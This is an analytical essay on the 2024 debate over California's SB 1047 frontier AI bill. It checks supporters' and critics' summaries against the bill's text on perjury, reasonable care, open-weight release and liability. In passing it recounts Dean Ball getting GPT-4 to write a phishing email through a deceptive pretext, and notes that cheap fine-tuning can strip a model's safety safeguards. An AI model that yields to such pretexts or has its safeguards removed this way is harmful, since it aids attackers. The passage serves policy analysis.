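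The argument is incomplete because the bill, unlike an ordinary negligence claim for damages, could be enforced against a developer before anyone was hurt. A company could therefore have lost a product that had not harmed anyone and might never have done so.

At the end, Mowshowitz lists three good reasons to oppose the bill: disbelief in catastrophic harm from AI, opposition to regulation on principle, and a belief that companies should go ahead even when their negligence would enable a catastrophe. Ball fits the first fairly well, since he accepted in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill would be a light-touch response if the danger were real. Few opponents seem likely to choose the third. Mowshowitz adds that someone might reasonably expect higher costs and smaller benefits than he did. This objection deserved a place on the list, since it was probably the most common serious one.

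### Greenblatt's four hours

Greenblatt (2024) published *Thoughts on SB-1047* on 30 May on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI safety. He wrote that the post had taken him about four hours, including reading the bill, and that he might have missed things.

Greenblatt expected the limited duty exemption to matter a great deal, because the first models above 10^26 FLOP would probably be harmless by the bill's standards and their developers could claim it. He drew the whole process as a flowchart. He was also blunter than Wiener about open-weight models, saying the bill would in practice stop companies from releasing the weights of large models with hazardous capabilities, though it did not ban releasing the weights of large models in general. He considered this a reasonable tradeoff but did not think the question was clear-cut.

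His proposed changes overlapped with Mowshowitz's, and in one case contradicted him:

- Drop the similar-performance test. Benchmarks are easy to game, and a plain computing threshold would ensure that covered models were expensive to train.
- Stop treating a model as a derivative once someone adds more than 25 percent to its training compute or cost.
- Use the same limit for "post-training enhancements", the later improvements that a developer had to allow for when judging whether a model was safe.
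- Perhaps raise the bar for a hazardous capability. His draft examples included doubling the pace of AI research and enabling a team of fewer than twenty people to kill over a million.

The 5 June text included versions of the first two changes, but it came only six days after his post, so the post is unlikely to have caused them.

In an appendix, Greenblatt wrote that he would oppose the bill if developers who had done reasonable tests on a harmless model could not count on the exemption. When the June amendments removed the exemption, he added a note near the top of the post saying that this raised costs without improving safety, and he became less sure of the bill. But he relaxed his own condition and did not oppose the bill, because he thought a developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous. The flowchart remained, so readers who skipped the note got an outdated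 account of the bill.

### How a sceptic came round

Scott Alexander opened *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024) by joking that if California's senate declared that the sky was blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green. He had seen people on Twitter say that SB 1047 would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. After reading Mowshowitz and looking at the bill, he concluded that it was "actually a pretty good bill" that other people had misrepresented.

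Alexander sorts the objections into four "dumb" ones and eight reasonable ones. The dumb ones include the claims that the bill would ban open-source AI and make large models too expensive to train. He discusses the reasonable ones at greater length and doesn't try to rebut every point. For example, he would have liked the law to be clearer about whether a chatbot has carried out a cyberattack if it writes a good phishing email and the criminal uses the stolen password to blow up a power plant.

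He also quotes the "refrain from initiating training" clause and says it makes less sense than the other rules, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Readers of his post could have checked Wiener's claim that the bill banned no training against this clause.

He responded to predictions by offering bets, which was fairer than calling them false. He did not expect big AI companies to leave the state, Meta to stop releasing open models in the near term, or compliance to take up a large share of anyone's budget.

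Like the campaign's FAQ, the post lists three kinds of disaster and omits the fourth, open-ended one. Its main text says the bill "specifically" limited the shutdown duty to copies in the company's possession, but a footnote calls the wording "a little ambiguous" and says Wiener's office had confirmed the narrower meaning to *Asterisk*. In his article, Mowshowitz had presented the same reading as plain from the bill's text.

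Alexander also had closer ties to the bill than his opening suggested. After the veto, he wrote in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that his former girlfriend had explained AI risk to Wiener, who took her seriously. He may well have doubted this bill at first, but he was already worried about AI. His change of mind is therefore better evidence that the explainers could reassure people who shared that worry than that they could persuade people who didn't.

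### Length, tone and trust in the courts

Supporters found Mowshowitz's work useful, and Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* referred readers to it for the details of the bill. An hour is a lot to ask of other readers, though. Mowshowitz arranged the Guide in layers to deal with its length, which was sensible provided that the top layers were correct. The Guide also had gaps. For example, it doesn't answer one reader's question about how California could claim jurisdiction over a model that a Texas company trained in Texas.

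His sarcasm was a more avoidable drawback. He promised to answer some objections "in the style they deserve", called one claim "obvious nonsense", and invited people who disagreed with him to speak into the microphone. Some of the jokes help explain the bill. He imagines Meta submitting a safety protocol that consists of laughing at safety, which shows that the definition of a protocol set no standard of quality and that a later section did. He also sympathised with people who were meeting legal language for the first time, and credited Ball with raising the alarm about AB 3211, another California AI bill, but a sceptic had to read past a lot of scorn to find this.

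The accusations of lying are harder to defend. Mowshowitz wrote that Andreessen Horowitz and Meta led a campaign to "knowingly spread false information", and Alexander thought that many people were "just outright lying" or at least heavily misrepresenting the bill. In these explainers, they showed that particular claims did not match the bill's text, but not that the people making those claims knew it. Alexander also acknowledged in a footnote that one of the disputed clauses could be read in more than one way.

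Mowshowitz and Alexander differed over how far to trust the courts. In February, Mowshowitz complained that critics imagined every law enforced to the letter, in which case "everyone would be in jail within the week". By May he agreed that it was useful to ask what a hostile government could do with a bill, but he expected real courts to protect a developer who had acted in good faith. Alexander was less confident in them. He had just been writing about a book which argued that courts had stretched the Civil Rights Act far beyond its original meaning, and he accepted that SB 1047 could turn out excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it.

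LessWrong readers argued the point under the Guide. One imagined Newsom seeing an offensive AI-generated picture on X and ordering the Attorney General to shut down Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, under the category of "other grave harms". A defender of the bill was confident that California's Supreme Court would apply the law as written, and offered to bet on it. The text supports him, because those harms had to be comparable in severity to mass casualties. The critic then retreated to a smaller prediction, that the new board would issue guidance on topics such as misinformation and companies would censor their models to be safe. The reply was that guidance did not bind anyone. That was true, but the August text required developers to "consider" applicable guidance from the state agency that housed the board, so a cautious company lawyer could not have ignored it.

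## Critics' annotated readings

Critics of SB 1047 had that cautious lawyer in mind. They judged the bill by what its words permitted, because neither Wiener's explanation of a clause nor Mowshowitz's expectation that judges would protect developers who acted in good faith could bind a future Attorney General or jury. They also argued that vague duties deter people whom nobody would sue. A company that gives a model away may earn little from it directly and can't take it back later. Keeping the model private is the easy choice if the company's lawyers don't know whether a jury would find its safeguards reasonable, and a wrong guess could bring a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of the training compute.

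Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, conceded that "no language in the bill expressly prohibits open technology" but found the bill more troubling for that reason, because an indirect restriction attracts less scrutiny than an explicit ban. Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion and releases open models, so his employer had a stake in whether the bill restricted them.

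Supporters could reply that juries in negligence cases already decided what was reasonable. But until August the bill would also have let the state seek large penalties when nobody had been hurt, so the critics' objection went beyond a general complaint about courts. Their argument does depend on describing the text accurately, since an alarming summary can deter developers just as a vague clause can.

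### The February reading

Dean Ball published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week Wiener introduced the bill. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he recalled staying up until 1 a.m. reading the introduced bill and writing about it. Ball analysed state and local policy for a living, but he wrote the piece as an independent researcher. He told readers that he was not writing for the Hoover Institution or Stanford University, and that he was not a lawyer. By the time of the veto, Lawfare was introducing him as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a policy institute at George Mason University.

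Ball began by quoting the definition of a covered model in full. His strongest point concerned the "similar performance" clause, which stayed in the bill in some form until June. Small open models had recently caught up with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, using a small fraction of its parameters. If small models also caught up with those trained with 10^26 FLOP, startups would come under the bill. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, had said that the duties did not apply to startups "developing less potent models". That was true, but Ball was worried about startups whose small models performed as well as the large ones.

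He also questioned a second test, for models "of otherwise similar general capability", because the bill did not specify what they had to be similar to. By 8 April the California Legislature had replaced that paragraph of the bill with one that named the comparison.

Several of his smaller points can be set against the California Legislature's introduced text.

| Ball's point in February | What the text supported |
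|---|---|
| Developers had to judge a model's safety before training it | Correct. They had to decide whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. If they could not, they could still train the model under the bill's other duties. |
| Developers had to follow all the official, industry and expert guidance, even where it conflicted | Correct. The bill told them to "implement all covered guidance" and had no rule for conflicts. The 16 April version shortened the list of sources. |
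| Some models had to go through a "regulatory process" before training | Misleading. Developers had to prepare safeguards and send the state a copy of their protocol, but they did not need its approval. |
| The new state office's fees might become an "implicit tax" on AI | A prediction. The text limited fees to the reasonable cost of administering that part of the bill. |

Ball's claim that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models" went further than the bill's text. The safety duties applied only to developers of covered models, and even a covered model could be exempt from most of them under what later became the limited duty exemption.

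Ball quoted the bill's release duties in a way that made them look stricter than they were. He listed three things a developer had to do, beginning with "Prevent an individual from being able to use the hazardous capabilities", but left out the line above the list, which required developers to "implement reasonable safeguards and requirements" for those purposes. He concluded that open release would be impossible. The duty would still have been very hard to meet for anyone releasing a dangerous model's weights, but it did not require success in every case. Readers of an annotated reading tend to assume that the quoted clause is complete, so an omission like this is harder to spot than a bad paraphrase.

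Ball had GPT-4 write a phishing email to show how little a developer can foresee. His request, in broken English, claimed to come from the IT director of a wastewater plant who needed staff to reset their passwords. The example illustrates well why intent is hard to detect, since GPT-4 could not have detected the trick. But it is a poor example of what the bill would punish. Under a clause Ball had quoted, a hazardous capability had to enable a disaster that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". GPT-4 was well below the bill's threshold for covered models, so Ball had shown that an attacker could get this help without one.

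His worst mistake was writing that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony". The introduced text did require a developer who claimed a model was safe to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest mistake does not qualify, and his statement was wrong when he made it. By 8 April it was even harder to defend, because the bill protected developers who made a "good faith error", provided that they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied with the other duties.

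### Are model weights dangerous by themselves?

Jeremy Howard approached the bill as an engineer. He had helped develop the training method behind modern language models, taught popular free courses and ran Answer.AI, a research lab registered to do business in California. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) wrote to the bill's authors on 29 April and labelled the submission personal rather than an official company statement. In the first paragraph, he disclosed his interest in how California regulated AI labs.

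Unlike Wiener's letters, the submission lists four sections by number, but it quotes almost nothing from them. The California Legislature's 16 April text, the version then current, supported its complaints about reporting duties and ambiguous guidance. The text did not support its warning that a broad definition of covered model might "inadvertently criminalize" well-meaning developers, because the penalties for breaking the safety duties were civil. The submission was partly right about "mandatory shutdowns". Developers had to be able to shut a model down and to describe when they would do so, and a court could order a shutdown, but most developers would never have had to carry one out. The submission's warnings that startups would give up and researchers would leave the state were predictions.

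Howard's longer essay of 17 June, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), explained his objection from the beginning. A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that multiplies and adds them. Howard printed the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, all tiny decimals, to show that they do nothing on their own. Someone first has to run the program and connect it to inputs and outputs, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. Howard used "release" for handing the weights and code to other people and "deployment" for running a system built on them, and argued that only deployment can directly cause harm.

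This distinction mattered because the big commercial labs mostly deployed their best models without releasing them. A rule against risky release would hardly affect them, but it could stop open developers altogether. Howard complained, with some justification, that the bill used both terms without defining either. In the April text, the main duties before launch applied to "commercial, public, or widespread use", which doesn't distinguish publishing weights from running a chatbot. He proposed regulating deployed systems and counting all the computing used to train the models inside them.

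He used Qwen 2, a Chinese model, to show how little control the original developer keeps. Its answers stated that Taiwan had never been a country and that reports of detention camps in Xinjiang were lies. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time to make a version called Dolphin, whose answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state and the camps as real. Under the 25 percent limit Wiener had recently announced, the original developer would have remained responsible for a version fine-tuned this little.

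Those answers would not have counted as critical harms, and Qwen 2 was not a covered model, but the same method can remove safeguards against building weapons. The April text also counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, so Howard's concern had a basis in the bill.

Howard's most surprising claim was that the bill covered almost no large models. The bill defined an AI model as a system that infers how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard argued that a base model does not do this because it has been trained only to predict missing words. Developers spend more than 99 percent of the computing on the base model, so fine-tuning alone would not reach the bill's computing threshold. But the definition says "can influence", and a base model's text can influence an environment once someone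 uses it. A court would also have been reluctant to decide that an act about frontier models applied to hardly any of them.

Two days later, Howard (2024) published a follow-up, *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*. He reported that Assembly privacy committee staff had told him the wording came from AB 2885, a bill to give several Californian laws the same definition of AI. The definitions behind that bill all described systems, which made a drafting mistake more plausible, though it didn't prove that the definition excluded models. Howard added a note about the discovery at the top of his earlier essay.

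In the follow-up, he also corrected his argument without saying so. On 17 June he had promised to show that regulating only deployment would not reduce safety. On 19 June he wrote that regulating only deployment "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm with the model". He now said lawmakers had to choose between keeping powerful models inside large companies and letting both good and bad people have them. This described the disagreement much better, and since the disagreement was about values, no change of definition could settle it.

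He still overstated one point when he called it a "basic mathematical necessity" that nobody can reasonably guarantee the safety of a model before it becomes part of a system. This may be true in practice for a very capable model, but a model can also be safe because it is too weak to help with a disaster. The bill still exempted such models on the day he wrote, and the legislature removed the exemption the next day.

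### Perjury and the future jury

By July the critics were writing more about courts. One of them was Context Fund, a small organisation that gives grants for open-source AI products and lists "open-source" among its values. It sensibly analysed successive versions of the bill, but its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* got the changes wrong. In the summary, Context Fund wrote that the revision set the covered-model threshold at $100 million "but does little else".

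The $100 million threshold had appeared on 5 June, two versions earlier. If Context Fund was comparing July with the spring, it had missed the removal of the limited duty exemption and the narrowing of the shutdown duty. If it was comparing July with late June, the threshold was already in the bill, but the definition of critical harm was new. Context Fund decided that little had changed, so it told readers that many of its earlier analyses still applied.

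Context Fund also wrote that developers would incur "criminal liability" by training a large model in California, because they had to sign a statement about future harms. The July text did require the statement to be made under penalty of perjury, but the crime would have been lying in it, not training a model. The summary was more useful on the Frontier Model Division's new board. Context Fund noted that the legislature would either appoint or confirm all five members, with no term limits. It concluded that a party controlling the legislature would indirectly control California's "entire AI industry", which greatly overstates the board's power to set standards for a few large models.

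Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and ran a fund that builds AI startups, recommended Context Fund's analysis to his readers. He had argued in an earlier letter that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. In a later letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) quotes two of the bill's requirements and asks how a developer could possibly comply. This letter is undated but matches the July text.

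One requirement was to describe the critical harms a model "might reasonably cause or enable". Ng pointed out that leading researchers disagreed about this, so a team might not know what to write under penalty of perjury. The uncertainty was real, but developers could honestly report it, and a developer with no intent to lie was not committing perjury. Ng partly acknowledged this when he suggested hiring experts to show "that you had no intent to lie".

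Ng's opening description of the bill probably worried more people than had reason to worry. He wrote that its reporting requirements applied to anyone who "fine-tune[s] models", as well as to companies whose models cost over $100 million. Someone who had fine-tuned a small model on a laptop could easily have thought this included them. But the July text counted only fine-tuning above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost roughly $30 million if a run at the main threshold cost $100 million. Ng had a stronger objection that the Frontier Model Division could change the fine-tuning threshold, since the $10 million minimum was not added until August.

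Ng then made his strongest point by imagining a developer who takes sensible precautions today and faces a jury several years later, after opinions about AI have changed. Jurors in a negligence case are supposed to judge what was reasonable at the time, but they know how things turned out, and a company can't get their verdict in advance. Ng made the danger sound criminal by writing about an "aggressive prosecutor" and a "conviction", but a case about inadequate safeguards would have been a civil suit by the Attorney General.

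Chamber of Progress, one of the technology trade groups leading the opposition, wrote to campaign against the bill rather than to help readers study the text. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists opponents and their best lines, including one from Howard's submission, then describes the bill itself. Much of that description was wrong even about the spring versions of the bill.

The trade group said the lighter rules for derivative models discriminated against startups because large companies favoured those models. The opposite was true for most of the industry, where large companies trained the expensive original models and so had to meet the bill's duties, while startups usually built products on top of them.

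Chamber of Progress also wrote that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. Only developers claiming the exemption had to affirm this, and claiming it had been optional since 16 April. The group was also wrong that developers had to imagine "every conceivable negative outcome". Under the April text, a developer acted unreasonably in claiming the exemption if it ignored foreseeable risks, and a risk was foreseeable only if a comparable developer or a recognised testing or standards body had identified it by the time of release.

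The trade group Chamber of Progress had meanwhile repeated the perjury claim from Ball's newsletter. It quoted an article he had written for *The Orange County Register*, which reused the wastewater plant example and said that developers "might be investigated for perjury". This was softer than his wording in February, when he said that a mistaken developer would be guilty. Chamber of Progress made the claim stronger again, warning that failing to foresee every harm could lead to a perjury charge. It correctly quoted the bill's words "under penalty of perjury" and gave the maximum sentence as four years, but it didn't tell readers that the crime requires a deliberate lie. The passage was still on its website in November 2024, three months after the legislature had removed the certification under penalty of perjury and more than a month after the veto.

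The group argued that the bill was unconstitutional because computer code is speech and the bill restrained it in advance. The Supreme Court cases it cited concerned indecent material online and violent video games, so they did not decide whether training an AI model is protected speech. Opponents would probably have made this argument in court if Newsom had signed the bill.

### After the August amendments

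Andreessen Horowitz's August letter also discussed jail and proof of safety, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the case for open models to a wider audience that month. Brooks published his article on 23 August, a day after the last amendments. He counted nine rounds of amendments, but LegiScan lists ten by that date, so he was probably working from the 19 August text. The clauses he discussed hardly differed between that text and the final one.

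He correctly identified why the bill was hard for open developers. They still had to protect their models against misuse and dangerous modification, including modifications by strangers. He was also right about the $10 million figure, since the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tuned version that cost less than that to make.

But Brooks described these duties as "binding guarantees". He wrote that a developer would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse its model to cause $500 million in economic losses. The amended bill required reasonable care, and it counted only losses from particular kinds of disaster. He drew comparisons with the use of software in malware and messaging apps in fraud, but ordinary fraud was not one of those kinds. A few lines later he complained that the bill relied on "hazy" standards of what was reasonable and appropriate. This was the better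 objection, because a duty of reasonable care leaves developers unsure what they must do. But it contradicted his first objection, since a guarantee is clear about what happens if it fails.

Brooks did the same with attribution, the duty to make a model's actions traceable. He quoted the words "accurately and reliably" and compared the duty to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers print. He left out that the duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", a limit that had been in the bill since February. Little tracing would have been possible for a model that anyone could download and run privately.

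Brooks made one mistake in the bill's favour. He wrote that "earlier drafts" had required a full shutdown capability, implying that the requirement had been removed. The final bill still included it, and supporters called it a "kill switch" in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. The requirement no longer covered copies outside the developer's control. MultiState's note on the June amendments, *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, had already described an exception for models under licences that anyone could obtain.

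Ball handled the amendments more openly than the campaign did in its FAQ. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he recommended his February reading as background but warned that many provisions had changed since then. The FAQ had no such warning. Ball praised Anthropic, the AI company whose letter had prompted many of the August changes, and said he had hoped for a workable compromise. But his three main objections had barely changed. He still thought that the regulator would be politically vulnerable, that the safety standards did not yet exist, and that liability would make open models difficult at the frontier.

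He listed the Frontier Model Division as his first objection even though the legislature had just abolished it. Further down, he explained that it survived "in all but name" as the Board of Frontier Models. This was partly right, but the board had inherited only some of the division's work. He reasonably expected official guidance to become binding in practice.

As he had in February, Ball shortened a clause in a way that made it more alarming. He wrote that critical harms included "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that users could trick nearly any existing model into doing this. Under the bill, the instructions counted only if the attack caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. He also feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability", which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. The text set the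 opposite standard, but Ball presented his concern as a fear that juries would not apply it properly, not as a reading of the clause.

Some of Ball's new points were better. The bill required developers to tell the Attorney General each year how their safety protocol might prove insufficient. A company with an open model would have had to admit in writing that strangers could retrain it, and a hostile lawyer could have used that admission in court. Ball also noticed that the bill did not specify what a developer should do if a safeguard against dangerous fine-tuning made the model worse for everyone else. A court would probably have weighed that drawback under "reasonable care", but developers would have had to guess how.

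From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* acknowledged that the bill had "genuinely improved", especially on criminal liability, but described the improvement as no longer arresting researchers for publishing open models. No version of the bill would have led to such arrests. The article therefore repeated the old error and told readers that Wiener had been wrong to deny it.

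Ball acknowledged that his reaction might simply come from "coming face-to-face with any compromise" on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed, at least for now. He did not think the evidence of catastrophic risk was strong enough to justify the bill, so better drafting could remove some of his complaints without changing his conclusion.

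## Would developers go to jail or have to prove safety?

Ball's warning about felonies and Brooks's complaint about binding guarantees belong to two disputes over the meaning of legal terms. In one, critics said that a developer who misjudged a model could go to jail. In the other, they said that developers would have to prove their models safe, which nobody can do when even a system's makers have to test it to discover its abilities. The two claims were most frightening together, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, combined them as early as 5 April, when it objected to both the perjury penalty and the certainty it thought developers would need before signing.

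The August amendments ended both disputes by removing the perjury clause and replacing the safety standard. For earlier versions of the bill, readers can answer more of the two questions from the text and ordinary California law than either side's slogans suggested.

### What an executive would have sworn to

In the spring, the bill required a developer that wanted the limited duty exemption to swear to its reasons for thinking a model harmless. The California Legislature's 3 July text, the last version with a perjury clause, instead required sworn certificates from every developer of a covered model. The first was due within 30 days of the model's release, and another was due every year while the model stayed in use. In the annual certificate, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to swear that the company had complied with its safety duties. The certificate also had to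 describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked all this.

Perjury is a narrow crime. Brookings explained that a California prosecutor must show that someone willfully stated that information was true while knowing it was false. An executive would not commit perjury by leaving out a danger that no one at the company had thought of.

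Y Combinator's June letter, which about 140 startups signed, left out this requirement. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quoted the letter's warning that "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". That was false under every version of the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* came closer to the law when it warned of jail for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new state agency, because "misrepresenting" at least suggests a deliberate lie.

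Wiener's first reply understated the risk of prison. In Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), he said that this was not a bill "that's going to send anyone to prison". But an executive who lied in a certificate could have gone to prison for perjury. Wiener was more exact ten days later in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", he wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about how a model will perform. He acknowledged that people who intentionally lied to the government would be criminally liable.

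He also compared the certificate with a tax return and a driver's licence application. Such declarations are common, but the comparison made the certificate sound easier to sign than it was. A licence applicant mostly swears to plain facts such as a name and address, while an AI executive would have sworn to an assessment of catastrophic risk.

The bill once explicitly protected developers who made a "good faith error". The California Legislature's Senate Judiciary staff described this protection in their report on the 20 March version. It was part of the limited duty exemption and disappeared with it on 20 June, the day before Politico published Wiener's reply. Perjury law still protected honest mistakes, but the July text used the phrase "good faith" in the whistleblower rules and not in the certification clause.

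SB 1047 could have settled the question with one more sentence, exempting false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Its 2025 successor, SB 53, included such an exemption in its ban on false or misleading statements, according to a California State Assembly staff report.

### The ambitious prosecutor

Critics had a better argument than the one about honest mistakes. After a disaster, an ambitious prosecutor could have used a perjury clause to do damage even without winning a conviction. Suppose an engineer emailed the chief technology officer to say the tests looked too weak, and the officer read the email, disagreed and signed the certificate. A prosecutor could present that email as evidence that the officer knew the certificate was false. The jury might well acquit, but only after a long and expensive defence.

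California's Penal Code makes the worry a little stronger, because it treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. Neither Wiener nor Andreessen Horowitz mentioned this rule in their letters to each other. An officer who swore without qualification that a model was safe would therefore have taken a bigger risk than one who described the tests and their limits. The July certificate called for assessments, so an officer could have given the more careful answer.

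Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case against the clause in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August (a16z, 2024). The firm answered his July letter under seven headings and, unlike him, cited the bill by section number. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer, who signed the letter, conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. He added that the precise test was whether a person acted willfully and knew the relevant facts.

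The letter also objected that an officer would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe their size. Lawyers would probably tell startups to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative to the state. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This objection holds even if no prosecutor brings a case.

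But the letter also warned that officers could face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". That contradicts the test the firm had just set out, because an officer who left out a danger that honestly seemed too remote to mention would not be swearing to a known falsehood.

Two other details weaken this part of the letter. The firm complained that developers would have to certify risks before their products went on sale. That was true of the exemption certificate in the spring, but the July certificates were due after release. The firm also quoted its disputed warning as referring to "startups and their founders", whereas Wiener had quoted it as referring to "model developers". The firm's version supports Wiener's complaint that the firm was frightening people the bill mostly did not cover.

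From the New World's *Block SB 1047* cited a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate as evidence that people would go to jail. The estimate was that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on "increased incarceration costs" because of the perjury clause. This is what convictions would cost if they happened. It doesn't show what would count as perjury, because jailing someone who lied deliberately costs a county as much as jailing anyone else. The article also suggested that developers could avoid the risk of perjury by not claiming the exemption, but under the California Legislature's 16 April text, developers without the exemption had to file sworn certificates too.

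Brookings sensibly answered the fear of prosecution by pointing out that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. The penalty mainly serves as a reminder to be truthful, so Brookings doubted that switching to civil liability for lying would change much. This also means supporters gave up little by dropping the clause. Figures on how often California prosecutors had charged executives over other sworn certificates would be good evidence, but Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz and Brookings gave none.

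### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The second dispute was about how sure a developer had to be. Under the July text, a safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The bill's only definition of the phrase was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer therefore needed only reasonable grounds for confidence that the risk was not unreasonable, and did not have to rule out all risk.

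In August, Andreessen Horowitz quoted the disclaimer accurately and fairly complained that the bill gave no other guidance on what the phrase meant. The July amendments had struck out a list of factors for proposed jury instructions, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies. A shorter list returned in August, in the enforcement section.

Courts have applied "reasonable care", the negligence standard that replaced "reasonable assurance", for centuries, so lawyers know how to argue about it even when the technology is new. Brookings thought that reasonable assurance probably demanded more rigour and that reasonable care gave developers more legal certainty.

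| | 3 July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Must provide reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Must set out steps that would meet the duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
| Tests | Must be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" | Must take "reasonable care to evaluate" the risk |
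| Guidance for juries | A state office drafts model instructions, which the Judicial Council may adopt or not | The bill lists four relevant considerations |
| Release | Banned if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable critical harm | Banned if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause or materially enable it |

For example, suppose a company spends $120 million on computing to train a model. It tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks as thoroughly as its competitors test theirs, and finds nothing dangerous. Nobody discovers that a certain series of prompts gets the model to write working attacks on the software that runs power stations. The chief technology officer signs the paperwork in good faith, and the company releases the model. Eight months later, criminals use it to cause $700 million in damage.

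The officer has not committed perjury under any version of the bill, because the officer believed what the certificate said. But under the July text, the Attorney General could argue that the company's tests were plainly not "sufficient" because they missed such a capability. The company would cite the disclaimer about certainty. The jury would have to decide how much confidence the protocol should have provided, and the bill gives little help with that. The missed capability would count heavily against the company, since "assurance" describes what the tests were supposed to deliver.

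Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a court would consider the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. On these facts, the company has a good defence. It would be in trouble if a competitor had routinely run a test that exposed the problem, or if the company's own engineers had asked for such a test and managers had refused. These considerations are "relevant but not conclusive" under the bill, so a company could not escape liability simply by copying careless competitors.

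The ban on release is harder to apply, because neither version refers to what the developer knew or could have found out. The state could have argued that an unreasonable risk existed even if careful tests had missed it. A court would probably have asked what a careful developer could have discovered, since the duties of reasonable care would otherwise have made little difference. But the harsher reading was possible, and it supported the critics' objection better than the word "assurance" did.

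If the company lost, the civil penalty for a first violation could reach $12 million, and the state could also seek damages. Victims might recover far more through ordinary tort suits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was more limited than Wiener had suggested, because contracts between developers and users often prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. That rule would not stop someone injured in a blackout from suing. The firm made a stronger argument that court orders to delete a model and penalties based on computing costs went well beyond existing tort law.

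### How "guarantee" spread

Critics began writing "guarantee" when the bill's wording made the term easier to justify. Until 20 June, a developer could claim the limited duty exemption only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. That is a demanding test, and the bill had no disclaimer about certainty until June.

In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Ball wrote that the bill would make developers "guarantee", under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. This example has the same flaw as Y Combinator's warning about jail.

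Organised opponents used the same language. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* linked the "guarantee" to the limited duty exemption. A June coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected to combining criminal and civil liability with "the precautionary principle", roughly the idea that people should show something is safe before they do it.

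The claim that developers would have to prove safety persisted after the exemption was removed from the bill. Brookings collected examples of critics saying developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. Opponents at Caltech called this "virtually impossible" at a time when the bill contained the disclaimer about certainty.

Even in September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk, the law professor Jess Miers wrote on Techdirt that developers could release a model only if they could "certify" that it posed no unreasonable risk "either now or in the future". She also described the "positive safety determination", the original name for the exemption. The legislature had dropped that name in April and the exemption itself in June.

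Supporters usually answered by pointing to the disclaimer, which told readers what the standard was not. After the August amendments, the campaign had a better reply in SafeSecureAI's *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to House Democrats who opposed the bill. It acknowledged that nobody can foresee every harm and gave this as the reason the bill required only "reasonable care". Sceptical readers who shared that concern could see that the bill already allowed for it.

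Opponents also changed their language, but their fear stayed much the same. In a letter to the Assembly on 23 August, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and its allies acknowledged that the amendments had "touched on" the perjury penalty, but warned that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs. In effect, this repeated the claim that developers would have to guarantee safety, and the amended text did not support it either.

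### Was reasonable care clear enough?

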